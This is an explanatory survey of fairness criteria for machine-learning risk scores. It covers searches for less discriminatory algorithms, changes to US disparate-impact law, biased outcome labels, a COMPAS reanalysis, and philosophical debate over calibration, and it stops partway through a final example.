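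Appeals of property assessments can improve accuracy while reducing fairness. A successful appeal corrects an assessment that was too high, but owners of expensive homes appeal more often. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. If the corrections go mainly to expensive homes, assessments become more accurate on average but also more regressive.

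The study's fairness criterion is vertical equity, the principle that a tax should treat people in different circumstances appropriately differently. It compares cheap homes with expensive ones and isn't one of the group criteria. Perfectly accurate assessments are proportional to home values, so they satisfy vertical equity, whereas a perfect predictor violates independence when base rates differ. The results therefore don't contradict the theorems about independence and separation, which concern other criteria and use the best possible score as the baseline.

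Most assessors also have plenty of room to improve. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors' valuations are already close to the best achievable. Their data came from a commercial broker whose records don't represent all sales, and homes that sell may differ from those that don't. Reweighting the sales in ten counties changed the results little. Sale prices, the outcome being predicted, may themselves reflect racial bias, and predicting them more accurately can't correct that.

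### Equally accurate models

Sometimes a developer can reduce a disparity without changing accuracy, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. This is called model multiplicity. The bank's flawed model, which rejects all 30 people at 0.6 in group b, has an accuracy of 72.5% and a gap in selection rates of 70 points. Another model might accept those 30 people but wrongly reject 30 of the 40 people at 0.6 in group a. Its accuracy would also be 72.5%, but its gap would be 10 points.

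*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024, a short version of their law review article *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*) argues that developers should have to look for less discriminatory alternatives. It draws on the American doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows that a practice has a disparate impact, and the defendant then shows a business need for it. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the need with less disparity.

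Black and colleagues object that plaintiffs rarely have the data or expertise to find another model, while developers routinely train and compare many. They argue that a firm can hardly call its model "necessary" if it could have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. They would require the firm to show at the second step that it had searched. The firm could try different features, settings and types of model, and record each one's accuracy and disparity. The choice of what to predict can also matter. In research on tax audits, predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether someone had cheated, reduced disparities without any new data.

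One real example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants and agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for White ones, then tried every subset of the model's features and various settings. It counted an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of the original's, and it found several such models with less disparity. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would compromise accuracy too much. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether two models perform equally well.

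That disagreement matters because a tolerance can hide a loss of accuracy. In the invented population, no model matches the best model's 75.5% accuracy with a smaller gap in selection rates. If the bank treats a difference of half a point in accuracy as negligible, it can cut the gap from 40 to 35 points, but it is still moving along the frontier and giving up a little accuracy. Black and colleagues accept that a model with few errors leaves less room to reduce disparities, but they think most models covered by civil rights law make enough errors for a search to be worthwhile.

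### Will the fairer model stay fairer?

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine whether firms can find these models and whether courts can recognise them. They show that past data alone can't answer these questions. If no two applicants are identical, a rule can memorise the outcomes in one dataset and accept everybody in another. This gives it perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for new applicants.

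Developers usually guard against this by testing a model on data they set aside. In court, the plaintiff may already have seen all the data, so none is left for an independent test. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose counting an alternative only if a court can reasonably expect that, on new cases, it will be as accurate as the original and significantly less disparate. They would be more sceptical of a complex neural network offered to replace a simple model, because complex models can fit chance patterns more easily.

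Searching through many models also favors those whose measured disparity is low by chance. Suppose 100 models have the same true disparity, and each measurement has an independent random error of about one percentage point. The lowest measured disparity will typically be about 2.5 points below the average, and this apparent advantage will disappear on new data.

To test how much of the advantage holds on new data, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 versions of each of several models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 of these versions, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data, and tested it on a third. The table compares the chosen versions with the average version on the Adult dataset. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

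| Model | Method of variation | Change in selection gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Resampling | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Resampling | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Resampling | −1.0 point | +0.012 |
| Random forest | New random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 |

Every search reduced the gap significantly. The random forests also gained a little utility, but logistic regression lost some. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with a tiny initial gap, no search reduced the gap significantly.

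Even on the Adult dataset, the chosen version had the smallest disparity on new data only 30% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. A firm that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms for this.

They also consider two defences a firm might offer. One is that finding the least discriminatory model is too hard. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. But if the firm knows everyone's true probability, it can efficiently find a model that is almost as good, so this defence fails if the law requires only significant improvements.

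The other defence is that the disparity is unavoidable if the model is to stay accurate. Laufer and colleagues prove that this follows from base rates alone only when a model is already extremely accurate. In the invented population, equalising selection rates must reduce accuracy only if the original model is more than 87.5% accurate. However, this limit includes rules that would require knowing who will repay. Using only the features and the group, the bank can't exceed 71.5% accuracy with equal selection rates, so the theorem doesn't show that there is an alternative the bank could use. Laufer and colleagues also note this limitation.

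A firm searching for a less discriminatory model must also decide when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth the cost of training another. The firm can then show that it has searched enough without proving that no better model exists.

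### American law in late 2026

In 2024, Black and colleagues hoped that federal agencies would require firms to search for alternatives. The agencies have since moved away from such a requirement. An April 2025 executive order directed them to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, a critical account by the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group.

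The change has gone furthest in lending. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, issued a final rule on April 22, 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, its official page on credit rules. The rule took effect on July 21 and removed a standard that dated from 1977.

The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). The Supreme Court had already confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes. In employment, Congress wrote the doctrine, including the step about alternatives, into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency can't repeal it by changing a regulation.

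States can also enforce their own laws. In guidance issued on September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in areas including housing, lending and employment (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026).

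## What if the recorded outcomes are themselves biased?

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing predictions with records, such as arrests, loan defaults or managers' ratings. But a court wants to predict crimes rather than arrests, and an employer wants to predict good work rather than high ratings. If the records are wrong more often for one group, the model with the highest measured accuracy will reproduce those errors.

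The theorems about unconstrained learning still hold, but they apply to the recorded outcomes, not the true ones. For example, among people who score 0.3, the arrest rate can be 30% in every group while the rate of offending differs between groups.

*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a paper on fair decision-making, distinguishes label bias from selection bias. Label bias arises when the recorded outcome, or proxy label, depends on a person's group as well as on what it is meant to measure. For example, students with the same potential may get different grades because of discrimination. Selection bias arises when outcomes are missing for some people and the gaps aren't random. For instance, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

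### A loss on the record and a gain in fact

Suppose a company trains a model on managers' ratings of past employees, with 100 people in each of two groups. A test shows that in each group, 50 people have a 0.8 probability of doing good work and 50 have a 0.2 probability. Managers rate everyone in group a correctly, but they rate half of the good workers in group b as poor. The recorded success rates in group b are therefore 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

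A model that uses the test result and the group learns these lower numbers. Its scores are perfectly calibrated to the ratings, since 20 of the 50 people it scores at 0.4 have a good rating. But 40 of those 50 actually do good work. At a threshold of 0.5, the company hires nobody from group b.

| Requirement, checked on the ratings | Hired from group a | Hired from group b | Accuracy on the ratings | True accuracy |
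|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 at 0.8 | Nobody | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal true positive rates | 50 at 0.8 | 50 at 0.8 | 72.5% | 80% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 47 at 0.8, 13 at 0.2 | 50 at 0.8 | 67.5% | 75% |

Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) raises actual accuracy by 15 points, to the highest level possible, but a researcher who had only the ratings would report that it lowers accuracy by 5 points. The constraint works because managers overlook half of the good workers in group b regardless of their test results. Hiring everyone at 0.8 therefore selects 80% of the good workers in group b, whether we count all of them or only those with good ratings.

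False positive rates don't have this property. The good workers with poor ratings count as false positives when the company hires them, so hiring everyone at 0.8 seems to give a false positive rate of 40% in group b and 20% in group a. To equalise these rates, the company has to choose less carefully in group a.

### Real traits and observed data

Whether a fairness constraint corrects a bias or creates one depends on how the records relate to reality. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the "construct space" of traits we would like to base a decision on from the "observed space" of things we can measure. A college might want students with grit, for example, but have only their answers to a survey about it. The paper defines a fair procedure as one that gives similar decisions to people who are similar in the construct space.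 Nobody can observe that space, so any claim that a procedure is fair needs an assumption about it.

They describe two such assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get" means that people who are similar in the data are similar in reality, and people who differ in the data differ in reality by about as much.
- "We're all equal" means that the relevant traits have nearly the same distribution in every group, so large differences between groups in the data come from the way someone measured them.

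Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", a procedure is fair if it treats people with similar data similarly. A yes-or-no decision can't quite do this, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Friedler and colleagues prove that under "we're all equal", giving all groups similar decisions guarantees non-discrimination, even if the data are biased. But if the groups really differ, equalising their decisions discriminates against the group that performs better.

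In the company example, 50% of group a and 25% of group b received good ratings. Someone who trusts the ratings will conclude that the groups differ, while someone who believes the groups are equal will conclude that half of group b's successes are missing from the ratings. Friedler and colleagues also mention a moral version of equality, in which groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control that shouldn't count against them. A constraint adopted for that reason doesn't correct a measurement, so we shouldn't expect it to improve predictions.

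### Noisier features for one group

The recorded outcomes may be correct while the features measure one group less well. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) attribute the loss of accuracy under an equal opportunity constraint to this problem. They assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, that half of each group has the outcome being predicted, and that data are unlimited.

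In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. They miss 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 equalises these rates but reduces accuracy in that group from 93.3% to 90.9%.

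Dutta and colleagues use Chernoff information, which approximates how small the error rate can be, to measure how well features separate people with different outcomes within each group. If Chernoff information is equal in the two groups, the most accurate rules also satisfy equal opportunity, at least under these approximations. If it is lower in one group, equal opportunity must make the predictions worse for at least one group.

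They then prove that there are always "ideal" data for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example, unqualified people in the ideal data average 0 in both groups. A cut-off of 2 would then be right 97.7% of the time in each group.

This second theorem shows only that suitable ideal data exist. It doesn't show that the data describe real people, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that many different ideal distributions could fit the same observations. The labels in their model are also correct, so the loss of 2.4 points is real for anyone who has to decide from these exam scores.

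They propose collecting more features as a remedy, and prove that a new feature improves the separation in a group exactly when it carries information about the outcome beyond the existing features. In the example, they add a second test on which qualified people in the disadvantaged group average 2 and unqualified people average 1. This raises the highest possible accuracy in that group to 94.3% and accuracy with equal opportunity to 92.7%.

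### Experiments with simulated bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan argue in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that much of the research is inconsistent because researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then judge those models by their accuracy on the same labels. Wick and his colleagues instead simulated data for which they knew the true outcomes, added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, and tested models against both the biased and unbiased versions. They found that once they accounted for the bias, fairness could often improve accuracy.

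The choice of method mattered, however. Theirs was semi-supervised, meaning that it also learned from people whose outcomes had not been recorded. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines the experiments, notes that every other fairness method they tried failed under selection bias. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair, and that all the experiments used synthetic data. The conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the meta-reviewer found the experimental validation weak.

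*How to be fair?* also tested reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight so that the outcome is equally common in every group. Reweighing corrected selection bias but not label bias. In the company example, a similar method does correct label bias. If each good rating in group b counts three times, half of that group's total weight comes from good ratings, as in group a. Among people at 0.8, good ratings then outweigh poor ones by 60 to 30, so the model recommends hiring them. A method that corrects a bias in one simulation may therefore not correct it in another.

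### When equal opportunity finds the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that what happened in the company example happens more generally. Their assumptions are strict:

- The best rule selects the same share of both groups and has the same error rate η in both, with its errors spread evenly over people. The groups therefore have equal base rates.
- The records for group a are correct.
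- In group b, a share β₊ of the people with the outcome and a share β₋ of those without it remain in the data. The records then wrongly show a share ν of the remaining people with the outcome as not having it. None of these shares depends on a person's features.
- There are unlimited data.

Let r be the share of the population in group b. The most accurate rule on the records that satisfies equal opportunity is then the best rule for the true outcomes if

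(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and a similar inequality also holds. The first term is the benefit of accepting the right people in group a, and the second is the apparent benefit, often negative, of accepting the right people in group b. Equal opportunity links the two decisions, because a rule that rejects everyone in group b must also reject every qualified person in group a. If the total is negative, the constrained model rejects everybody. The other inequality ensures that it doesn't accept everybody.

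In the company example, r = 0.5, η = 0.2, ν = 0.5 and nobody is missing, so the left side is 0.2 and the method works. It would fail if group b made up more than three-quarters of the population, because the correct records for group a would then have too little influence. If group b is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, Blum and Stangl show that the method works however many records are missing or wrong, as long as some correct ones remain.

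The constraint can reduce true accuracy when outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose the test only distinguishes people at 0.6 from people at 0.4. The ratings in group b are then 0.3 and 0.2, and the inequality fails. Without a constraint, the company hires the better half of group a and nobody from group b, which gives a true accuracy of 55%. With equal opportunity, it hires nobody, and true accuracy falls to 50%. The best rule would reach 60%.

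Other criteria work in fewer cases. Equalized odds can work when records are missing, but not when they are wrong. Blum and Stangl consider equal selection rates inadequate for both problems. They are right about missing records, because when many qualified people are absent from group b's data, the best rule selects a smaller share of those who remain. But equal selection rates can work when records are wrong and none are missing. In the company example, they lead to the same rule as equal opportunity.

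The company also has an easier solution in that example. Because the test means the same thing in both groups, the company could train the model on group a alone or hide the group from the model. If it hid the group, everyone at 0.8 would get an average score of 0.6, and the company would hire them all. Blum and Stangl's theorem is useful when different features predict success in the two groups, so that group b needs its own rule.

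### Relaxing the assumptions

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain the result in a simpler way. If a person in group b has a true probability p, the biased data show a probability of

(1 − ν)p / [(1 − c)p + c], where c = β₋/β₊

This rises with p, so the bias doesn't change the order of people within the group. The model still ranks the candidates in group b correctly, and its only error is applying the wrong threshold to them. An equal opportunity constraint can provide a better threshold.

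They prove that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They then relax the other assumptions:

- Errors can vary from person to person, provided that the error rate never exceeds a limit below one half and base rates remain equal. The same inequalities, with the limit in place of η, then guarantee success.
- Any population will do if the ideal rule may decline to decide uncertain cases. The constrained model then agrees with the ideal rule about everyone whom the ideal rule decides, as long as the ideal rule satisfies equal opportunity among them.
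- Any class of models will do if its most accurate member satisfies equal opportunity, base rates are equal, and small distortions of the probabilities wouldn't change which member is most accurate. The bias must then be mild in certain respects. For example, the data must lose people with and without the outcome at nearly the same rate.

All these extensions still assume that the best rule is fair when measured against the true outcomes. If it weren't, the constraint would exclude the rule we want to find.

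Sharma and Deshpande also study recurring bias, as when a company retrains a model on new ratings that pass through the same managers. If half of group b's remaining good ratings disappeared in each round, the company's constrained model would hire nobody after the third round. They consider these models of bias too simple to represent the historical and social biases in real data.

### Rearrest and reoffending

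Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the argument about biased outcomes to COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica investigated. They first test whether race itself raises a defendant's score by comparing Black defendants with similar defendants of other races. They use three methods: reweighting the groups until their other traits match, matching similar individuals, and a causal forest, which uses many decision trees to group similar defendants and compares scores within each group. They report that Black defendants' scores are 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method.

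These methods can adjust only for traits in the data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables, which includes age, sex, marital status and custody status, has no count of earlier arrests or convictions. Some of the difference may therefore come from defendants' criminal records.

They also find that a logistic regression trained on the data amplifies the disparity. COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk 2.07 times as often as others, and the regression did so 2.66 times as often. The increase alone doesn't show that the regression is biased, because applying a threshold often widens a gap. In the original invented population, the groups' base rates differ by a factor of 1.6 and their selection rates by a factor of 2, even though every score is exactly right.

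They then trained models to equalise the shares of Black and other defendants labelled low risk. The first row below gives the accuracies they report, and the other rows follow from their counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

| | Black defendants, before and after | Other defendants, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 76.0% and 52.5% | 81.9% and 78.2% |
| Accuracy in predicting rearrest | 72.6% and 59.4% | 75.8% and 72.4% |
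| Labelled low risk | 65% and 98% | 87% and 99% |

They describe the changes in the first row as losses of 30.93% and 4.51%. These are relative changes, equal to 23.5 and 3.7 percentage points. The figures also seem to measure how well the models reproduce COMPAS's own labels, because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that the original dataset doesn't show who reoffended and use follow-up data to find out. Measured against actual rearrests, the losses are 13.2 and 3.4 percentage points.

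Even these smaller losses are larger than equal selection rates require, because the constrained model labels nearly everyone low risk. The constraint reduced overall accuracy in predicting rearrest from 74.2% to 65.9%. Taking the original model and changing the labels of 136 randomly chosen Black defendants from high to low risk would also have equalised the rates, with an accuracy of about 69.6%.

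When the model was required to satisfy equalized odds, they report a relative loss of 6.11% for Black defendants and a gain of 1.6% for others. Measured against rearrests, accuracy fell by no more than a percentage point in either group. But the model didn't fully meet the requirement. Among defendants who were later rearrested, it labelled 51% of Black defendants and 72% of the others as low risk.

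Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that all such losses in accuracy are measured against the wrong outcome. Courts care about crimes, especially violent ones, and arrests are a biased measure of them. They cite figures showing, for example, that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. A constraint that makes a model worse at predicting rearrest may therefore leave it just as good at predicting reoffending. They conclude that a constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects no more bias than the arrest data contain.

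They never measure accuracy in predicting offences, and they concede that a constraint could "overcorrect or undercorrect". By their own counts, the constrained model moved a net 204 Black defendants from high to low risk, and police later rearrested 143 of them. Even assuming that none of the other 61 reoffended without being caught, the change would improve accuracy in predicting reoffending only if more than 41 of the 143 had committed no new offence.

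If police arrest White people less often for the same conduct, the records are missing some White defendants' offences. Correcting that error would raise White defendants' estimated risk, but the constrained model lowered it.

The argument is stronger if the court cares only about violent crime. Many rearrests would then be irrelevant, and labelling nearly everyone low risk could easily be more accurate. But that gain would come from changing the outcome being predicted, and a model trained to predict violent crime could achieve it without a fairness constraint.

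### Past decisions as the outcome

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report similar results from an earlier study, by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, of American mortgage applications in 2019. It used the same causal methods and found that Black applicants were less likely to be approved. A model trained on these decisions increased the disparity by more than 13%. The researchers then constrained the model to equalise approval rates.

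| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 17.40 points | 1.46 points |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 |

Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants, while the false positive rate rose by 362%. The average approved loan was also 36% smaller for Black applicants.

The recorded outcome here is whether a lender approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid, so a "false positive" is someone the model approved but a lender had rejected. Some of these people would have repaid and others would have defaulted, but the data can't show how many. The study is good evidence that measured accuracy can fall when a model stops reproducing biased decisions, but it gives no estimate of what the lender would gain or lose.

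### Why the records can't settle the question

Now suppose a second company has exactly the same ratings as the first, but its managers make no mistakes. People in group b really do have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, so equal opportunity lowers true accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%. Because the two companies have identical data, no one can tell from the data alone which one needs the constraint.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) stresses this limit in its discussion of Friedler and colleagues' framework, where the construct space is unknowable. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proposes a method for balancing several fairness criteria and acknowledges a similar limit. The method can correct biased measurements only if the recorded outcomes are close to reality.

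Correcting the recorded outcomes directly has advantages when outside evidence is available. The first company could ask independent assessors to re-rate a sample of employees. If they found that managers overlook half of the good workers in group b, the company could divide that group's scores by 0.5, turning 0.4 and 0.1 back into 0.8 and 0.2. The same correction works in the harder case, where the equal opportunity constraint led the company to hire nobody. In the second company, the assessors would find no errors, so the company would leave the scores unchanged.

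Blum and Stangl suggest estimating the share of wrong labels by comparing the two groups' recorded base rates, which requires no assessors. But this method assumes that the true base rates are equal, so using it in the second company would change ratings that were already right.

Removing a feature sometimes improves predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, consider two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, so using the neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest. But the same number of arrests under heavier policing suggests less offending, so using the neighbourhood makes predictions of crime worse.

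Developers can also train on an outcome closer to the one they care about, such as rearrests for violent offences instead of all rearrests. But violent rearrests are relatively rare, so the model has fewer examples to learn from, and the records still depend on whom the police arrest.

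## Is calibration within groups enough to call a model fair?

Even if the records are accurate and a model's scores are calibrated within every group that anyone has checked, the model can still select one group far more often than another and make more mistakes about one of them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a fairness constraint would then have anything to correct. Some hold that, of the usual statistical criteria, fairness could require only calibration. Others think calibration is so easy to satisfy that it shows little about how a model treats people.

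### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) looks for an algorithm that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

In his example, everyone receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal.

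| Criterion | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

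The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could predict better. Yet it violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collects from the literature, including two ratios that the table omits. It satisfies only calibration within groups, and would do so however people and coins were distributed. Hedden concludes that the other ten criteria aren't necessary for fairness. The violations arise because the coins in room B are harder to predict, not because of unequal base rates, the usual source of conflict between criteria. Equalising both error rates would lower overall accuracy from 70% to 60% at best, entirely by making predictions in room A worse.

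Hedden's conclusion covers only unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. His positive argument for calibration is brief. He says that without it, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. In a 2020 blog post, he adds that passing the coin test doesn't prove that calibration is necessary for fairness, since some other fair algorithm might violate it.

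Hedden also doesn't think calibration is sufficient. Fairness may also restrict how an algorithm works, for example by forbidding it to use race or close substitutes for race. Such a ban can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Then a score must use the room to be calibrated. Hedden would rather give up the ban on using group membership than calibration.

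### One threshold for everyone

A similar argument applies to decisions. In the bail study by Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors, the single risk threshold that served the public best also treats equally risky defendants alike. In his abstract for a talk at Columbia (*Measuring Fraud and Fairness*), Goel argues that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it should protect, and that treating people with similar risks similarly is often better.

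According to the same abstract, calibration provides "little guarantee that decisions are equitable". A calibrated score may be a poor estimate of risk for many individuals, so treating similar risks alike requires good estimates as well as a common threshold.

Even with good estimates, a common threshold is fair only if mistakes are about equally harmful to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Long argues that decision-makers should use different thresholds if an error harms one group more. If wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing someone, a court should detain people whose risk exceeds 50%. If wrongful detention is twice as bad for people in one group, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs, the threshold for that group should be two-thirds. A defender of equal treatment could accept this, because the court would still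 weigh each person's losses in the same way.

### How a calibrated score can exclude good applicants

A score that assigns everyone their group's base rate is calibrated, but Liu and colleagues call it "pathological". In the invented population of 200 people, this score is 0.64 for everyone in group a and 0.39 for everyone in group b. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts all of group a and rejects all of group b. It therefore lends to 20 people in group a who each have a 0.2 probability of repaying, and rejects 10 people in group b who each have a 0.9 probability.

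A lender can get a similar result without using group membership. Suppose high-income applicants have a 0.9 probability of repaying, low-income applicants have a 0.4 probability, and the two groups live mostly in different neighbourhoods.

| Neighbourhood | Group a: high and low income | Group b: high and low income | Overall repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 64 and 16 | 16 and 4 | 80% |
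| South | 8 and 12 | 32 and 48 | 60% |

The lender ignores income and scores everyone by neighbourhood, 0.8 in the north and 0.6 in the south. Within each neighbourhood, both groups have the same mix of incomes, so the score is calibrated for both. If the lender requires a 0.7 probability of repayment, it accepts everyone in the north and rejects everyone in the south, including 40 people with a 0.9 probability of repaying, 32 of them from group b. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods in this way, a practice known as redlining.

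| Score based on | Squared loss | Accepted, groups a and b | Accepted people who repay, a and b | Good payers rejected, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 0.20 | 80 and 20 | 80% and 80% | 16% and 75% |
| Neighbourhood and income | 0.15 | 72 and 48 | 90% and 90% | 15% and 33% |

Both scores are calibrated, and at this threshold both also satisfy predictive parity. Someone who checked only these criteria would have no reason to prefer the second. But the scores have different losses, and a model trained on data that include income would learn to use income. If the lender never collects income, ordinary training will produce the neighbourhood score, which is the best possible score from the available features even if those features are inadequate.

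### What can unequal error rates show?

The error rates in the last table show the problem that calibration misses. Before the lender uses income, it rejects 75% of the good payers in group b and 16% of those in group a. A gap that large would give an investigator reason to look for missing information. But a gap remains after the lender adds income, because group b has fewer people with high incomes.

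Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, defends comparing errors across groups as evidence of possible unfairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her 2020 article on measuring algorithmic fairness focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Someone has to decide how many innocent people a court may detain to avoid releasing one dangerous person, and the court should apply the same standard to every group. If the ratio differs between groups, the court may not have done so. Hellman doesn't treat the difference as unfair in itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

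In the invented population, the bank uses a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, which gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. It still makes 20 false positives and 4 false negatives in group a, compared with 13 and 12 in group b. An investigator could see from the scores and the threshold that the bank applied the same standard to both groups, but one who saw only the error counts might suspect that it had a lower standard for group a.

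Hedden accepts that violations of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness, so he and Hellman disagree less than it might appear. Both would reject a rule that every fair algorithm must have equal error rates, but neither would tell an auditor to ignore a large gap in those rates.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin alone, which we could learn by tossing it many times. A court can't release the same defendant over and over to measure how often they reoffend, so a risk model has to learn from other people who resemble the defendant.

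Viganò and colleagues compare two models for setting a driver's insurance premium. One uses only the driver's own record, while the other also uses the accidents of people of the same age and sex. Many philosophers believe we should treat people as individuals, and that judging someone by what similar people have done needs a justification. Preventing serious harm could provide one. But Viganò and colleagues suggest that this justification might hold only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, which a criterion such as equalized odds might ensure.

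They introduce this condition for the sake of argument and don't claim to know which criterion would satisfy it. Their main point is that it is logically possible for a criterion to be unnecessary for predictions about coins but necessary for predictions based on other people's data. It is less clear why using other people's data should require equal error rates in particular, since the model uses such data to make predictions about everyone, including members of the group with fewer errors.

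Hedden's paper also has a second version of the example that partly avoids the objection. It starts with any algorithm that predicts loan defaults or new offences from people's features and whose scores match their true probabilities. The people are then assigned to rooms at random. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, but it would be strange to say that the algorithm is unfair to anyone because of their room.

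But unlike assignment to a random room, race affects where people live, what they earn and what records exist about them. Hedden acknowledges this and replies that he needs only one fair algorithm that violates a criterion to show that the criterion isn't always necessary for fairness. He is right, but this leaves open whether the criterion matters for race in a particular country.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views on which a model calibrated within groups might still be unfair. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it predicts less well for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve those predictions without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Grant points out that poor people who would repay a loan often have no way to show that they differ from their neighbours. In the coin example, the labels in room B might be close to 0.5 because past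 injustice left lenders with worse evidence about the people its coins represent.

Hedden would attribute that injustice to society, not the algorithm, and would often prefer to correct it without changing the algorithm. He compares the problem to that of a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality. The city can charge every driver the same rush-hour fee and separately cut taxes for low earners, instead of designing a complicated fee to do both. But he grants that the better remedy may be politically impossible, and that this can be a good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm. Developers rarely control remedies such as tax policy, so they may often be in this position.

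### What does a score mean for one person?

Calibration is attractive partly because a score of 0.8 seems to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration can't guarantee this, because everyone belongs to many groups. In one of Hu's examples, everyone has a score equivalent to 80%, and there are equal numbers of people in each of eight groups. Their actual probabilities of the outcome are as follows:

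| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

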